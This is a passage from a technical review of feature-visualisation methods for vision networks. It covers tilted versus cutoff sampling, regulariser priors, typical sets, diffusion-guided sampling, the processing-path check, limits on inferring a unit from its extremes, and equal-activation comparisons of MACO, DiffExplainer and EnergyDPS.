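| KL divergence from $p$ | 6.61 nats | 5.39 nats |
| Images below 3 | 0% | 39% |
| Images between 3 and 3.25 | 57% | 10% |

High activations become rare so quickly on a normal curve that most of the images above the cutoff are only just above it. Zhou and colleagues call this boundary bias. For a small margin $\delta$, the share of kept images within $\delta$ of the cutoff is about

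$$\frac{f(m)}{P(s > m)}\,\delta$$

where $f$ is the density of activations. On a normal curve this share grows as the cutoff rises. If the density instead fell by a constant factor of $e$ per unit of activation, 22% of the kept images would lie within 0.25 of the cutoff, however high it was. How serious the bias is therefore depends on the shape of the unit's upper tail, which a researcher can measure.

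The bias disappears for a unit whose activation is always either 0 or 16, because any cutoff between those values keeps exactly the images that activate it. A tilt with an average activation of 8 would fill half of the set with images that don't activate the unit. Many SAE features are off for most images, so they may be closer to this on-or-off case than to the normal curve.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that cutoffs are unstable. In the normal example, raising the cutoff from 3 to 3.25 removes 57% of the images and raises the average to 3.52. Total variation distance measures such a change as the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. (It is unrelated to the total-variation penalty on pixels.) The distance is 0.57 for this change of cutoff, but only 0.09 when a tilt is adjusted to raise its average by the same amount.

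They add that the KL divergence between two cutoff distributions can be infinite even when the cutoffs are almost equal. This is true in one direction, because the higher cutoff gives zero probability to images that the lower one allows. In the other direction, the divergence between the distributions with cutoffs at 3 and 3.25 is only 0.85 nats. They also warn that a tiny change in the cutoff can replace many of the samples and suggest a different meaning. This applies when a few images are picked at random from above the cutoff. In a ranked list, raising the cutoff only removes images from the bottom.

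### A theorem about the chosen criteria

Zhou and colleagues prove that the tilted distribution is never further from $p$ than a cutoff distribution with the same average activation. The proof is short, because they define the tilted distribution as the closest one that reaches the required average, and the cutoff distribution is one of the candidates. In fact, for any $q$ with the same average as $q_\beta$,

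$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$$

In the normal example, 6.61 is 5.39 plus 1.22, and the 1.22 is the divergence of the cutoff distribution from the tilted one.

The result therefore depends on judging the methods by KL divergence and average activation. If every image had to have an activation above 3, the cutoff would be the better method, because 39% of the tilt's images don't meet that requirement.

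The theorem also does not show that people learn more from tilted samples. KL divergence counts every difference from natural images, including those that would help a viewer. If a unit responds to the handle of a lawn mower, pictures of handles on a plain white background would show this more clearly than pictures of mowers in gardens, even though they would be much further from $p$. Zhou and colleagues agree in their discussion that interpretability is not the same as realism. Their theorem still measures interpretability by closeness to $p$, so only tests with people can show whether the advantage matters.

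### The top four of a million photographs

The boundary argument concerns large retrieved sets, but people usually look at only a handful of images. If the activations of a million photographs followed the normal curve, about 1,350 would exceed 3. The top four would average about 4.6, and only about 9% of the tilted samples would exceed that. These four would still be bunched just above the fifth photograph's activation of about 4.4, but they would all activate the unit strongly.

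Zhou and colleagues also complain that retrieval returns a few extreme examples that do not represent the unit's usual behaviour. This complaint fits the top four images much better than their first. The two complaints describe opposite problems, and which one applies depends on how many images the researcher keeps.

Drawing photographs at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta s(x)}$ also tilts a dataset, without needing a generative model. In the normal example with $\beta$ at 3.28, a million photographs would provide about as much variety as 21 independent samples from the tilted distribution, which is enough for a small grid of real images. If $\beta$ were raised until the average $s(x)$ matched that of the top four photographs, almost all the weight would fall on the few highest-ranked ones.

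### The prior implied by a regulariser

Regularised gradient ascent looks for the highest value of $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$. The same image is the peak of the distribution

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{s(x)}\, e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

This has the form of a tilted distribution, except that $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ replaces $p(x)$. The regulariser therefore acts as an implicit prior, a description of what images are like before the unit has any influence. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the picture reflects both what the unit responds to and what the regulariser favours, the same objection Engstrom and colleagues raised.

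Writing out the implied priors shows how crude they are. An L2 penalty with $\lambda$ = 1/2 gives

$$e^{-\lambda R(x)} = e^{-\frac12 \sum_i x_i^2}$$

which is Gaussian noise, with every pixel value varying independently around grey with a standard deviation of 1. A random image from this prior is pure static. A total-variation penalty makes neighbouring pixels more alike, but images drawn from its prior would still be rough, cloudy textures with no objects in them.

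This static doesn't appear in practice because the search returns the peak instead of a random sample. The peak of the L2 prior is a flat grey image, and adding the unit's activation to the objective makes a pattern appear on the grey. Sampling would give much worse pictures than searching with a prior this crude.

### Why a peak is not a typical sample

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose that each is independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as in the L2 prior. The most probable image is the one with every value at zero. But the squared values of a random image add up to about 196,608, so its distance from zero is about

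$$\sqrt{196{,}608} \approx 443$$

Almost every sample lies at a distance between 441 and 446 from the peak. An image near the peak is far more probable than any single image at a distance of 443, but there are vastly more images at that distance. According to a bound in Zhou and colleagues' paper, the chance that a sample lies within half that distance of the peak is less than one in $10^{12{,}000}$.

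*StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models, describes the region that contains nearly all samples as the typical set. For noise with $D$ values, it consists of the images for which

$$\Bigl| -\tfrac{1}{D}\log p(x) - h \Bigr| \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance and $h$ is the average of $-\frac{1}{D}\log p(x)$ over samples, about 1.42. For the all-zero image this quantity is about 0.92, so the image is outside the typical set precisely because it is too probable. *StressDream* adds that a typical sample also has other statistics close to their expected values, such as the spread of its pixels. The all-zero image has no spread at all.

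Something similar to the Gaussian case happens with models trained on photographs. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability. Starting from partly noisy images, they used an approximate method to find a highly probable clean image behind each one. Very noisy images gave blank pictures, moderately noisy ones gave cartoon-like drawings, and slightly noisy ones gave blurry pictures. The training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, at every noise level they tested, none of 512 ordinary samples was more probable than the image their method found.

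Blurring photographs of faces always raised their estimated probability, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across the original and blurred photographs, this probability had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by its compressed file size.

A better regulariser would therefore not fully solve the problem. Even if $R(x)$ were exactly $-\log p(x)$, the search would return the peak of the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. That image would probably be smoother and simpler than any photograph that activates the unit.

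*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) reports that the probability of natural images varies strongly with their content. Unlike samples of Gaussian noise, photographs therefore do not all lie on one thin shell, and some may be closer to a peak in probability than others.

### An atypical peak can still be informative

Suppose that $p$ is the Gaussian noise above, and that a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $s(x) = w \cdot x$, where the weights $w$ have a total length of 1. Its activations then follow the standard normal curve from the earlier example. Tilting with $\beta$ = 3.28 adds the pattern $3.28\,w$ to every noise image:

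$$q_\beta = N(3.28\,w,\; I)$$

The peak of this distribution is $3.28\,w$, which shows the unit's weights exactly, on a clean grey background. Its activation is 3.28, the same as the samples' average activation. Every sample contains the same pattern, but under static about 135 times as strong. Four samples would look like plain static, and it would take an average of about 18,000 to make the pattern as strong as the remaining noise.

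In this example, the peak is extremely unrepresentative of the samples, but it explains the unit far better than they do because it leaves out all the variation that doesn't affect the unit's response. A peak can therefore be a good guide to the unit even though, as Zhou and colleagues rightly say, it is a poor guide to what the tilted distribution looks like.

Photographs differ because the variation that doesn't affect a unit consists of backgrounds and objects that people can recognise and compare, rather than static. Real units are also not linear over such a wide range, so they may behave differently at their peaks. How much this matters can't be determined from the argument about typical samples, because it depends on how the network processes the image at the peak.

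Zhou and colleagues also prove that a search ending near the peak, rather than exactly on it, covers almost none of the typical samples unless its errors are nearly as large as the typical distance. The proof assumes that the search always ends near the same peak. The mean-image starts and diversity terms described earlier can lead the search to several peaks, although each may also be atypical.

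### Whether guided sampling really samples

EnergyDPS adapts diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a method for restoring damaged photographs. It guides sampling by the unit's activation instead of by how well the image matches the damaged photograph. Both methods rely on the plug-in estimate described earlier.

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, argue that diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) behaves more like a search for a peak in probability than like a sampler. They shrank ImageNet photographs to an eighth of their width and height, used DPS to restore them to 512 × 512 pixels, and compared it with StableSR, a diffusion model trained for this task. At almost every setting, an unguided model moved the image in a direction closer to StableSR's than DPS did.

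The setting that gave the best images also showed one of the clearest signs of poor sampling. For a true sampler, the average direction should be zero. With very weak guidance, the average over 1,000 starting images was about as close to zero as StableSR's, but the restored images were poor, with an FID of 131. Strong guidance improved the FID to 58 but raised the average direction from about 0.4 to 5.9. Choosing the guidance strength by how the images look may therefore make the sampling less correct.

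DPS also produced much less varied images. Over 50 samples, the average standard deviation of a pixel was 0.045 for DPS and 0.394 for StableSR. (The paper gives exactly the same figure, 0.3939, for StableSR's average direction, so one of the two may be a copying error. Its example images also show more variety for StableSR.)

These results are a serious concern for EnergyDPS, but they may not fully apply to it. A small photograph determines most of the content of the restored image, whereas a single activation constrains the image much less, so the diffusion model's randomness can vary the image more. Until someone measures how much EnergyDPS samples vary, similar images from it could mean either that the unit responds to one thing or that the sampler has settled on one peak of the distribution.

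### The two-dimensional experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their claims about cutoffs on an artificial problem in which each "image" is a point on a plane. The points form four round clusters, centred at (±2, ±2), with a standard deviation of 0.8. The activation depends only on a point's direction from the origin. It is 0 towards the upper right, 4 towards the upper left and lower right, and 8 towards the lower left:

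$$s(x) = 4\,\bigl(1 - \cos(\theta(x) - \pi/4)\bigr)$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the angle of the point. For average activations of 5, 6 and 7, they chose the cutoff and the tilt that reach that average exactly. The table shows the share of points just above the cutoff (within 0.05 of it, as a fraction of all points above it), the total variation distance from $p$, and the change in the distribution when the average rises by 0.08.

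| Average activation | Share near the cutoff, cutoff / tilt | Distance from $p$, cutoff / tilt | Change, cutoff / tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03% / 1.01% | 0.203 / 0.150 | 0.017 / 0.013 |
| 6 | 1.40% / 1.04% | 0.418 / 0.314 | 0.032 / 0.015 |
| 7 | 1.86% / 0.83% | 0.620 / 0.510 | 0.035 / 0.019 |

The tilt does better on every measure, as the theory predicts, but this problem is much easier than visualising a rare feature. The distance between a cutoff distribution and $p$ equals the share of points that the cutoff removes, so even the strictest cutoff here keeps 38% of the points, while the cutoff in the normal example keeps 0.135%. Boundary bias is also slight, because a quarter of the points belong to the cluster with the highest activations. Fewer than 2% of the kept points lie within 0.05 of the cutoff, compared with 15% in the normal example.

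The comparison mentioned earlier, in which EnergyDPS stayed closer to $p$ than retrieval and regularised optimisation did, used the same plane. A finite set of points has no finite divergence from a continuous distribution, so the researchers replaced each point with a small Gaussian blur. Retrieval here kept as many of the top points as needed to reach the required average, so the comparison tests the large retrieved sets described by the theory rather than only the top four points.

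The comparison with regularised optimisation is weaker still. The regulariser rewards points for being higher on the plane, regardless of where the clusters are. Because the activation never exceeds 8 while the reward keeps growing with height, the objective has no maximum unless something limits the search. The bad result shows that a poor regulariser leads away from $p$, but it is weak evidence about total variation or VITAL. The experiment also cannot test the argument about typical samples, because samples near the peak of a Gaussian are not unusual in two dimensions. About 22% lie within half the typical distance from the peak, compared with practically none in 196,608 dimensions.

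### What the highest activations leave out

As the activation of the tennis-ball feature rises, its generated images shift from courts to balls. Someone who looks only at extremes can miss this shift. Zhou and colleagues use this one feature as an illustration to argue for describing a feature by a whole distribution.

However, samples from a single tilted distribution may include few images from the lower range of activations. In the normal example with $\beta$ at 3.28, only about 2% of samples have an activation below 1.25. Generating images at several activation levels revealed the courts. A researcher can do the same with retrieval by taking photographs from several points in the ranking, which would also avoid the risk that the diffusion model added the courts.

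The same kind of shift appears in other networks. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each neuron's activations into ranges and labels each range separately. Lower ranges often matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones matched more complex objects. The change can also be less orderly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another neuron responds to different types of birds at different activation levels.

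To find out how much the lower activations matter, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They then calculated what share of a neuron's total effect came from the photographs that activate it most.

| Photographs included | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
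| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 photographs has, on average, about nine times the effect of an average photograph, but they are so few that nearly all of the total effect comes from other photographs. The measure adds up the sizes of the changes whether they help or harm the prediction, so many small effects that would cancel out still count in full. This probably exaggerates the importance of weak activations. These figures are for neurons. For SAE features, the top photographs may account for a larger share of the effect, because the autoencoder sets most weak responses to zero.

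Some apparent changes of meaning may come from the dataset. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes neurons in words, and its descriptions fit the top 0.1% of images quite well, but the top 1% and 5% often show rather different things. According to the paper, the dataset has few images of each complex concept. In ImageNet's validation set, for example, each class makes up exactly 0.1% of the photographs, so if a neuron responded to only one class, the photographs ranked below the top 0.1% would have to show something else.

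## Whether networks process synthetic images as they process natural ones

Two images can activate a unit equally strongly for different reasons. A photograph of a cat might raise a classifier's "cat" output through units that respond to whiskers, paws and fur, while a synthetic image might raise it through a texture that photographs rarely contain. The synthetic image would then not show how photographs activate the output. Comparing activations in the layers before the output can reveal the difference.

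### The processing-path check

Geirhos and colleagues reason that photographs of the same class share features, so they should activate some of the same units as the network processes them. If a visualisation of the "cat" output explains how the network handles cats, it should activate those units too. The researchers tested this on InceptionV1 by visualising class outputs with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*. They chose class outputs because these have known targets, unlike hidden units.

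In each layer, they compared three kinds of pairs:

- two photographs of the same class;
- two photographs of different classes;
- a visualisation and a photograph of its class.

Their measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's activations for each image and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If $\rho_{\text{same}}$, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ and $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ are the average correlations for the three kinds of pairs, the score for a layer is

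$$\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

The score is 1 if visualisations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. If the average similarity to photographs of a class is 0.5 for other photographs of that class, 0.3 for photographs of other classes and 0.35 for visualisations, the score is 0.25.

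The analysis covered 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest of which had 802,816 activations. Comparing every pair of validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each and computed only a fraction of the correlations. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stays near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, cat photographs are about as similar to cat visualisations as to photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. The score rises in the last third, though some rise near the end is expected because the search optimises each image for the class output and the last layers feed directly into it. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

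Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and running this check on every new method.

### How to read a low score

The experiment covers one old network, one visualisation method and ten class outputs. The researchers acknowledge that other networks might give different results. Hidden units could also behave differently from class outputs.

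Scores in the earliest layers are weak evidence. These layers respond mostly to edges and colours, which photographs of all classes contain, so $\rho_{\text{same}}$ and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ are probably close together there. The score is divided by the gap between them, so a small gap magnifies small differences. If $\rho_{\text{same}}$ were 0.32 and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ were 0.30, a visualisation at 0.29 would score −0.5. The researchers left out layers where the gap was below 0.01, and they accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in its low-level features. The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because units there respond to textures and parts of objects.

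To test whether any unusual image would score badly, the researchers recalculated the two photograph baselines with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and with NINCO, whose photographs show things outside ImageNet's classes. In both datasets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers conclude that a simple change of distribution does not explain the low scores, unless the change is far larger than the one from ImageNet to NINCO.

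This control is less convincing than it seems, because it compares NINCO photographs with one another, whereas the original test compares two different kinds of image. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would match the original test more closely. If drawings that the network classifies correctly also scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low score would be little help in judging whether a picture is a good explanation.

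A visualisation can also score badly because it leaves out things irrelevant to the unit. For the unit that responds to mower handles, a clear picture of a handle on a white background would score low because it would not activate the units for grass, wheels and sky that photographs of mowers activate. Weighting each activation by its relevance to the output, as VITAL does when it matches activations, would reduce the check's bias against such pictures.

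The correlation also compares activations position by position. The 802,816 activations in the largest layer come from 64 channels with 112 × 112 positions each. Photographs often have the object in the middle, surrounded by background, whereas many visualisations repeat parts of the object across the whole frame. The same channels could therefore be active for both, but at different positions. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

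These objections weaken the result but don't account for it. If a visualisation of an aeroplane activated the units for wings much as photographs do, it should still resemble photographs of aeroplanes a little more than photographs of pizzas.

### How to read a high score

Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualisation of realistic cows on grass would pass the check, but it would mislead anyone who concluded that the unit detects cows.

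Photographs retrieved from a dataset always pass a test of whether the network processes them as natural images, because they are natural images. Misleading photographs also pass, such as baseballs retrieved for a unit that may respond to stripes, so the test cannot show whether retrieval gives the right explanation. It mostly measures how natural an image is, using the network's activations instead of human judgement.

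Rank correlation also does not depend on the overall strength of the activations. An image that activated every unit in a layer ten times as strongly as a photograph did would correlate perfectly with it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) uses a similar comparison to test feature attribution, which marks the parts of an image that matter for a prediction. It reports the cosine similarity between two sets of activations, which is unaffected by their overall strength, and adds the mean squared difference to take strength into account. Adding mean squared difference to the check would be useful for visualisations, because their activations are often far outside the normal range.

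### Images that start from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* repeats the check with a different kind of synthetic image. Its method starts from a photograph $x_0$ and looks for an image that maximises

$$s(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|a(\tau(x)) - a(\tau(x_0))\|$$

where $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise and $a$ is the list of activations in a fairly early layer. The penalty keeps the network's early processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph.

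The researchers changed 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes so that each activated its own class output more strongly. They again used InceptionV1 and measured similarity with Pearson correlation. Conventional visualisations again had low correlations with photographs through most of the network. With a moderate penalty, the altered photographs correlated with other photographs of their class at least as well as those photographs did with one another. The average for the altered photographs excluded each one's correlation with its own original.

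The method itself partly ensures that its images pass, because it starts from photographs, and an unaltered photograph of the class would pass too. The results without the penalty are more informative. When $\lambda$ was zero, the images drifted away from photographs and became more like conventional visualisations. A very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse scores in later layers.

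The paper calls the best images "super-natural" because they follow the typical path of their class more closely than photographs do. This can happen if, for example, each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern shared by the class and an unrelated individual pattern of equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but an image with only the shared pattern has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them. Such an image is a kind of average, and no photograph looks quite like it. An unusually high score can therefore also mean that an image is atypical, much like the peaks in probability described earlier.

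### MACO, VITAL and diffusion-based images

No one seems to have published results of the check on MACO, VITAL or images from diffusion models. The closest result for MACO is the distance from class photographs given earlier, but a single distance per network does not show where in the network the paths of synthetic and natural images differ.

Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images from several methods with photographs of five dog breeds, using activations in the layer before the class scores. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, VITAL's images lay in the middle of the right breed's photographs, while images from the Fourier method and MACO clustered together far from any photograph. DeepInversion's images also landed among the right photographs, but it was hard to see a dog in them, so matching photographs in this layer does not guarantee an understandable image.

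VITAL would probably do well on the full check, because it matches the activations of real images in several layers. Testing it on those layers would be close to circular, so the layers it does not match would be a better test. Even a perfect match by VITAL's measure would not guarantee a high correlation, because the measure ignores positions. If a reference image has activations of 9, 2, 1 and 0 at four positions, an image with 0, 1, 2 and 9 in the same positions has zero loss but a rank correlation of −1.

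Zhou and colleagues evaluate EnergyDPS by activations, image quality, and ratings from people and language models, none of which tests whether the network processes the generated images as it does natural ones. Their SAE features have no class labels, so the check could instead compare the generated images with photographs that activate the feature equally strongly, using random photographs as the lower baseline. Diffusion images would probably score higher than conventional visualisations because they look more like photographs. But a realistic lawn added by the diffusion model would raise the score even if the feature doesn't respond to grass.

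### Why the extremes do not determine the rest

Even a perfect search would show only where a unit's activation is highest. Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what a viewer can infer from this. They assume that the viewer knows the images with the lowest and highest activations, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, and the activations themselves, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. The viewer uses a fixed rule to predict the activation $f(x)$ for every other image.

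A viewer who always guesses halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every function $f$ and every rule, there is another function with the same minimum and maximum for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

An image with only one pixel is enough to show why. Let the pixel $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and consider two units:

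$$f_1(x) = \min\!\Bigl(1, \max\!\Bigl(0, \tfrac{x - 0.5}{0.3}\Bigr)\Bigr), \qquad f_2(x) = \min\!\Bigl(1, \max\!\Bigl(0, \tfrac{x - 0.2}{0.3}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

| Pixel value | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of $f_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have an activation of 0 at $x = 0.2$ and 1 at $x = 0.8$, and neither ever goes lower or higher. A visualisation that shows these two images is equally correct for both units. At $x = 0.5$, however, one unit is off and the other is fully on, so any prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Each unit reaches its extremes over a whole range of pixel values. Tilting the flat parts slightly would make 0.2 and 0.8 the only extremes and barely change the gap at 0.5.)

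If $x$ measured how furry a picture is, both units would have the same very furry picture as their visualisation, but only one would respond to a moderately furry photograph.

### When prediction is possible

Knowing what kind of function a unit computes might help to predict its output $f(x)$. Geirhos and colleagues considered increasingly simple kinds of function and asked whether the maximum and minimum are enough to predict $f(x)$ exactly or approximately, or at least to tell which of the two it is closer to.

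| What the viewer knows about the function | Exact or approximate value | Closer to maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise error | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
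| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee, though a prediction may still happen to be right. For convex functions, the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

A limit on the slope helps because it stops the activation from changing suddenly. In the one-pixel example, the extremes are 0.6 apart and their activations differ by 1. If the slope could not exceed 1/0.6, the function would have to be a straight line between them, and its value at 0.5 would be 0.5. At twice that limit, both $f_1$ and $f_2$ are possible again. Ordinary image classifiers have very steep slopes in some directions, as adversarial examples show. Adversarial training reduces these slopes, but probably not by enough for the theorem to guarantee good predictions.

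The extremes of a linear function do not determine the function. Take an image with two pixels between 0 and 1, and compare $f_1(x) = x_1$ with $f_2(x) = 1 - x_2$. Both are 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. The problem arises because the limits on pixel values push the search into a corner whatever the exact weights are. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could fix this. In the previous section, for example, a linear unit's weights appeared at the peak under an L2 prior. For a linear unit, a regulariser can make the picture more informative as well as easier to look at.

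### Top photographs and other sets of images

The argument also applies to retrieval. Two functions can agree on their top five or ten photographs and still behave very differently on other images, even similar ones. If all the top photographs in the furry example had values of $x$ above 0.8, both units would have an activation of 1 on all of them, and the viewer still wouldn't know how either unit responds at $x = 0.5$.

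A photograph from the middle of the ranking would distinguish the two units, so the theorem is a good reason to show images from the whole range of activations. These images still guarantee nothing about an unrestricted function, which could take any value between them, but they help if activations change gradually from one photograph to the next.

The tilted distribution is an interesting exception in principle. Because $q_\beta(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$, anyone who knew both distributions exactly could calculate

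$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q_\beta(x)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}$$

for every image that $p$ allows. A full description of the tilted distribution thus determines how the activation varies across natural images. Four samples from it do not.

### How much the worst case matters

The theorem also covers neural networks and functions that only increase, so the usual objection that it is a worst-case result about unrestricted functions is too strong. The other part of the objection is that real units come from training on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce.

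The proof for trained networks depends on a chosen training set as well as a chosen function. The training images are drawn uniformly from all possible images, so nearly all of them are static, and they are labelled so that the best possible network computes exactly the misleading function. This shows that some training data would produce a misleading unit, but not that photographs would. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often misleading units arise in practice, because answering that would require a much better understanding of which functions training tends to produce.

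The theorem also sets a very demanding standard, because a rule fails if it predicts even one image badly, and that image could be static. Faithfulness, as defined here, concerns only natural images. A viewer who correctly predicted the unit's response to every photograph but not to static would fail the theorem's standard, yet would understand the unit well enough for most purposes.

Someone who controls a network can also deliberately alter it so that synthetic or retrieved visualisations mislead viewers while its accuracy hardly changes.

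Experiments with people show that visualisations can be useful despite the theorem. In a study by Borowski and colleagues, participants guided by synthetic images picked the more strongly activating of two photographs 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the theorem, because the same people would do badly on other functions with the same extremes. They add that the task was easier than the one in the theorem, because one photograph in each pair produced a very high activation and the other a very low one.

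Under the theory, simpler units should be easier to interpret, and the researchers tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. They started from photographs that strongly activated each unit, ran activation maximisation and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. The correlation weakened when they included later steps. Interpretability showed no relationship with how far the whole search strayed from a straight line (0.02). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary, and testing several path lengths and two measures made it more likely that they would find one correlation by chance.

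## Comparisons on the same features at equal activation

Weakening a unit's influence on the images nearly always makes a method's pictures look better. EnergyDPS's images, for example, stay closest to the diffusion model's usual output when its guidance is weak. If one method's images activate a feature at 6 and look like photographs, and another's activate it at 16 and look slightly odd, the first method may be better or may just be set to give the feature less influence. A fair comparison therefore needs images of the same feature at about the same activation.

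Equal activation does not make two images equally accurate guides to what the unit responds to, though, because very different pictures can activate a feature almost equally, as in the great white shark experiment. Matching activations only prevents a method from doing well in the comparison with images that barely activate the unit.

The comparison of VITAL with older methods did not match activation levels, and VITAL's images activated inner neurons more strongly than those from MACO or the Fourier method. This mismatch probably does not explain why people rated VITAL's images higher, because raising MACO's images to the same activation would probably have made them even less natural. But the size of VITAL's advantage at equal activation is unknown, and Görgün and colleagues report that viewers had low confidence in VITAL's images of inner neurons.

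### One hundred features of DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues compared MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS at similar activations. They trained a transcoder on a middle layer of DINOv3 and randomly picked 100 of its features from those with high activations. They set each feature's target level from the four ImageNet images that activate it most, then tuned each method to reach about that level. They compared the resulting images using two automatic image-quality scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Six raters, four of them human, also scored from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept.

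| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Mean human rating | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4's rating | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini's rating | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS comes first on every measure of the pictures, although on NRQM it practically ties with DiffExplainer. (The paper's text describes its NRQM as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's, which does not fit the paper's own numbers.)

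The average activations differ by less than 8%, but the matching is looser for individual features. On feature 9863, DiffExplainer's images activate about 1.9 higher than MACO's, and on feature 4831 the reverse is true. Differences of this size seem unlikely to account for a one-point gap in the ratings. A more important limit is that the study compares the methods at only one activation level, close to the top of what ImageNet images reach. A method that looks worse at 16 might look just as good at 8, where many natural images that activate a feature would fall.

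*DEXTER* could not be compared at equal activation, because it reached only 1.4 on feature 9863, the wing-like one mentioned earlier, while DiffExplainer reached 16.5. Both methods search for a prompt, so the obstacle is probably DEXTER's restriction to real words rather than prompt search itself. However, Zhou and colleagues describe the search over words as unstable, so a better search might have found a prompt that activated the feature more strongly.

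The result also depends somewhat on the layer. In layer 5, EnergyDPS has a QualiCLIP score of 0.72, compared with 0.44 for MACO. In layer 25, both score 0.43, although EnergyDPS still has a much higher NRQM (7.87 against 4.46).

### What the image-quality scores reward

QualiCLIP, introduced by Agnolucci, Galteri and Bertini (2024) in *Quality-Aware Image-Text Alignment for Real-World Image Quality Assessment*, estimates how good a picture looks to people without comparing it to an original. According to the survey *Quality Assessment in the Era of Large Models* (2024), its developers degrade images artificially and train CLIP to match them with opposing prompts that describe good and bad quality. NRQM has an even narrower purpose, which is to judge software that enlarges small pictures and fills in the missing detail. Ma, Yang and colleagues present it in *Learning a no-reference quality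 metric for single-image super-resolution*. It measures low-level statistics that reveal the software's artefacts and uses them to predict the scores that people would give.

Neither QualiCLIP nor NRQM depends on which unit the pictures were made for. If somebody shuffled EnergyDPS's 100 sets of pictures among the features, so that the tennis-ball feature got the pictures made for the heart-shape feature, for example, the average of each score would stay the same, and only the activation in the table would change.

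Another experiment in the same paper gives evidence for this concern. Zhou and colleagues replaced EnergyDPS's ImageNet-trained diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. Although a model trained on faces should be poor at showing hearts, tennis balls or mesh, this version still scored 0.48 on QualiCLIP, higher than MACO and DiffExplainer, and 6.74 on NRQM, only 0.04 below the ImageNet version.

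The researchers point to the drop in quality, 0.10 on QualiCLIP, as evidence that a narrow prior distorts the explanation. But the face model still beats MACO on both scores, which suggests that they measure realism more than faithfulness to the unit. The researchers do not report the activations or the ratings for this experiment. If the face model's images activated the features only weakly, the comparison would also not be at equal activation.

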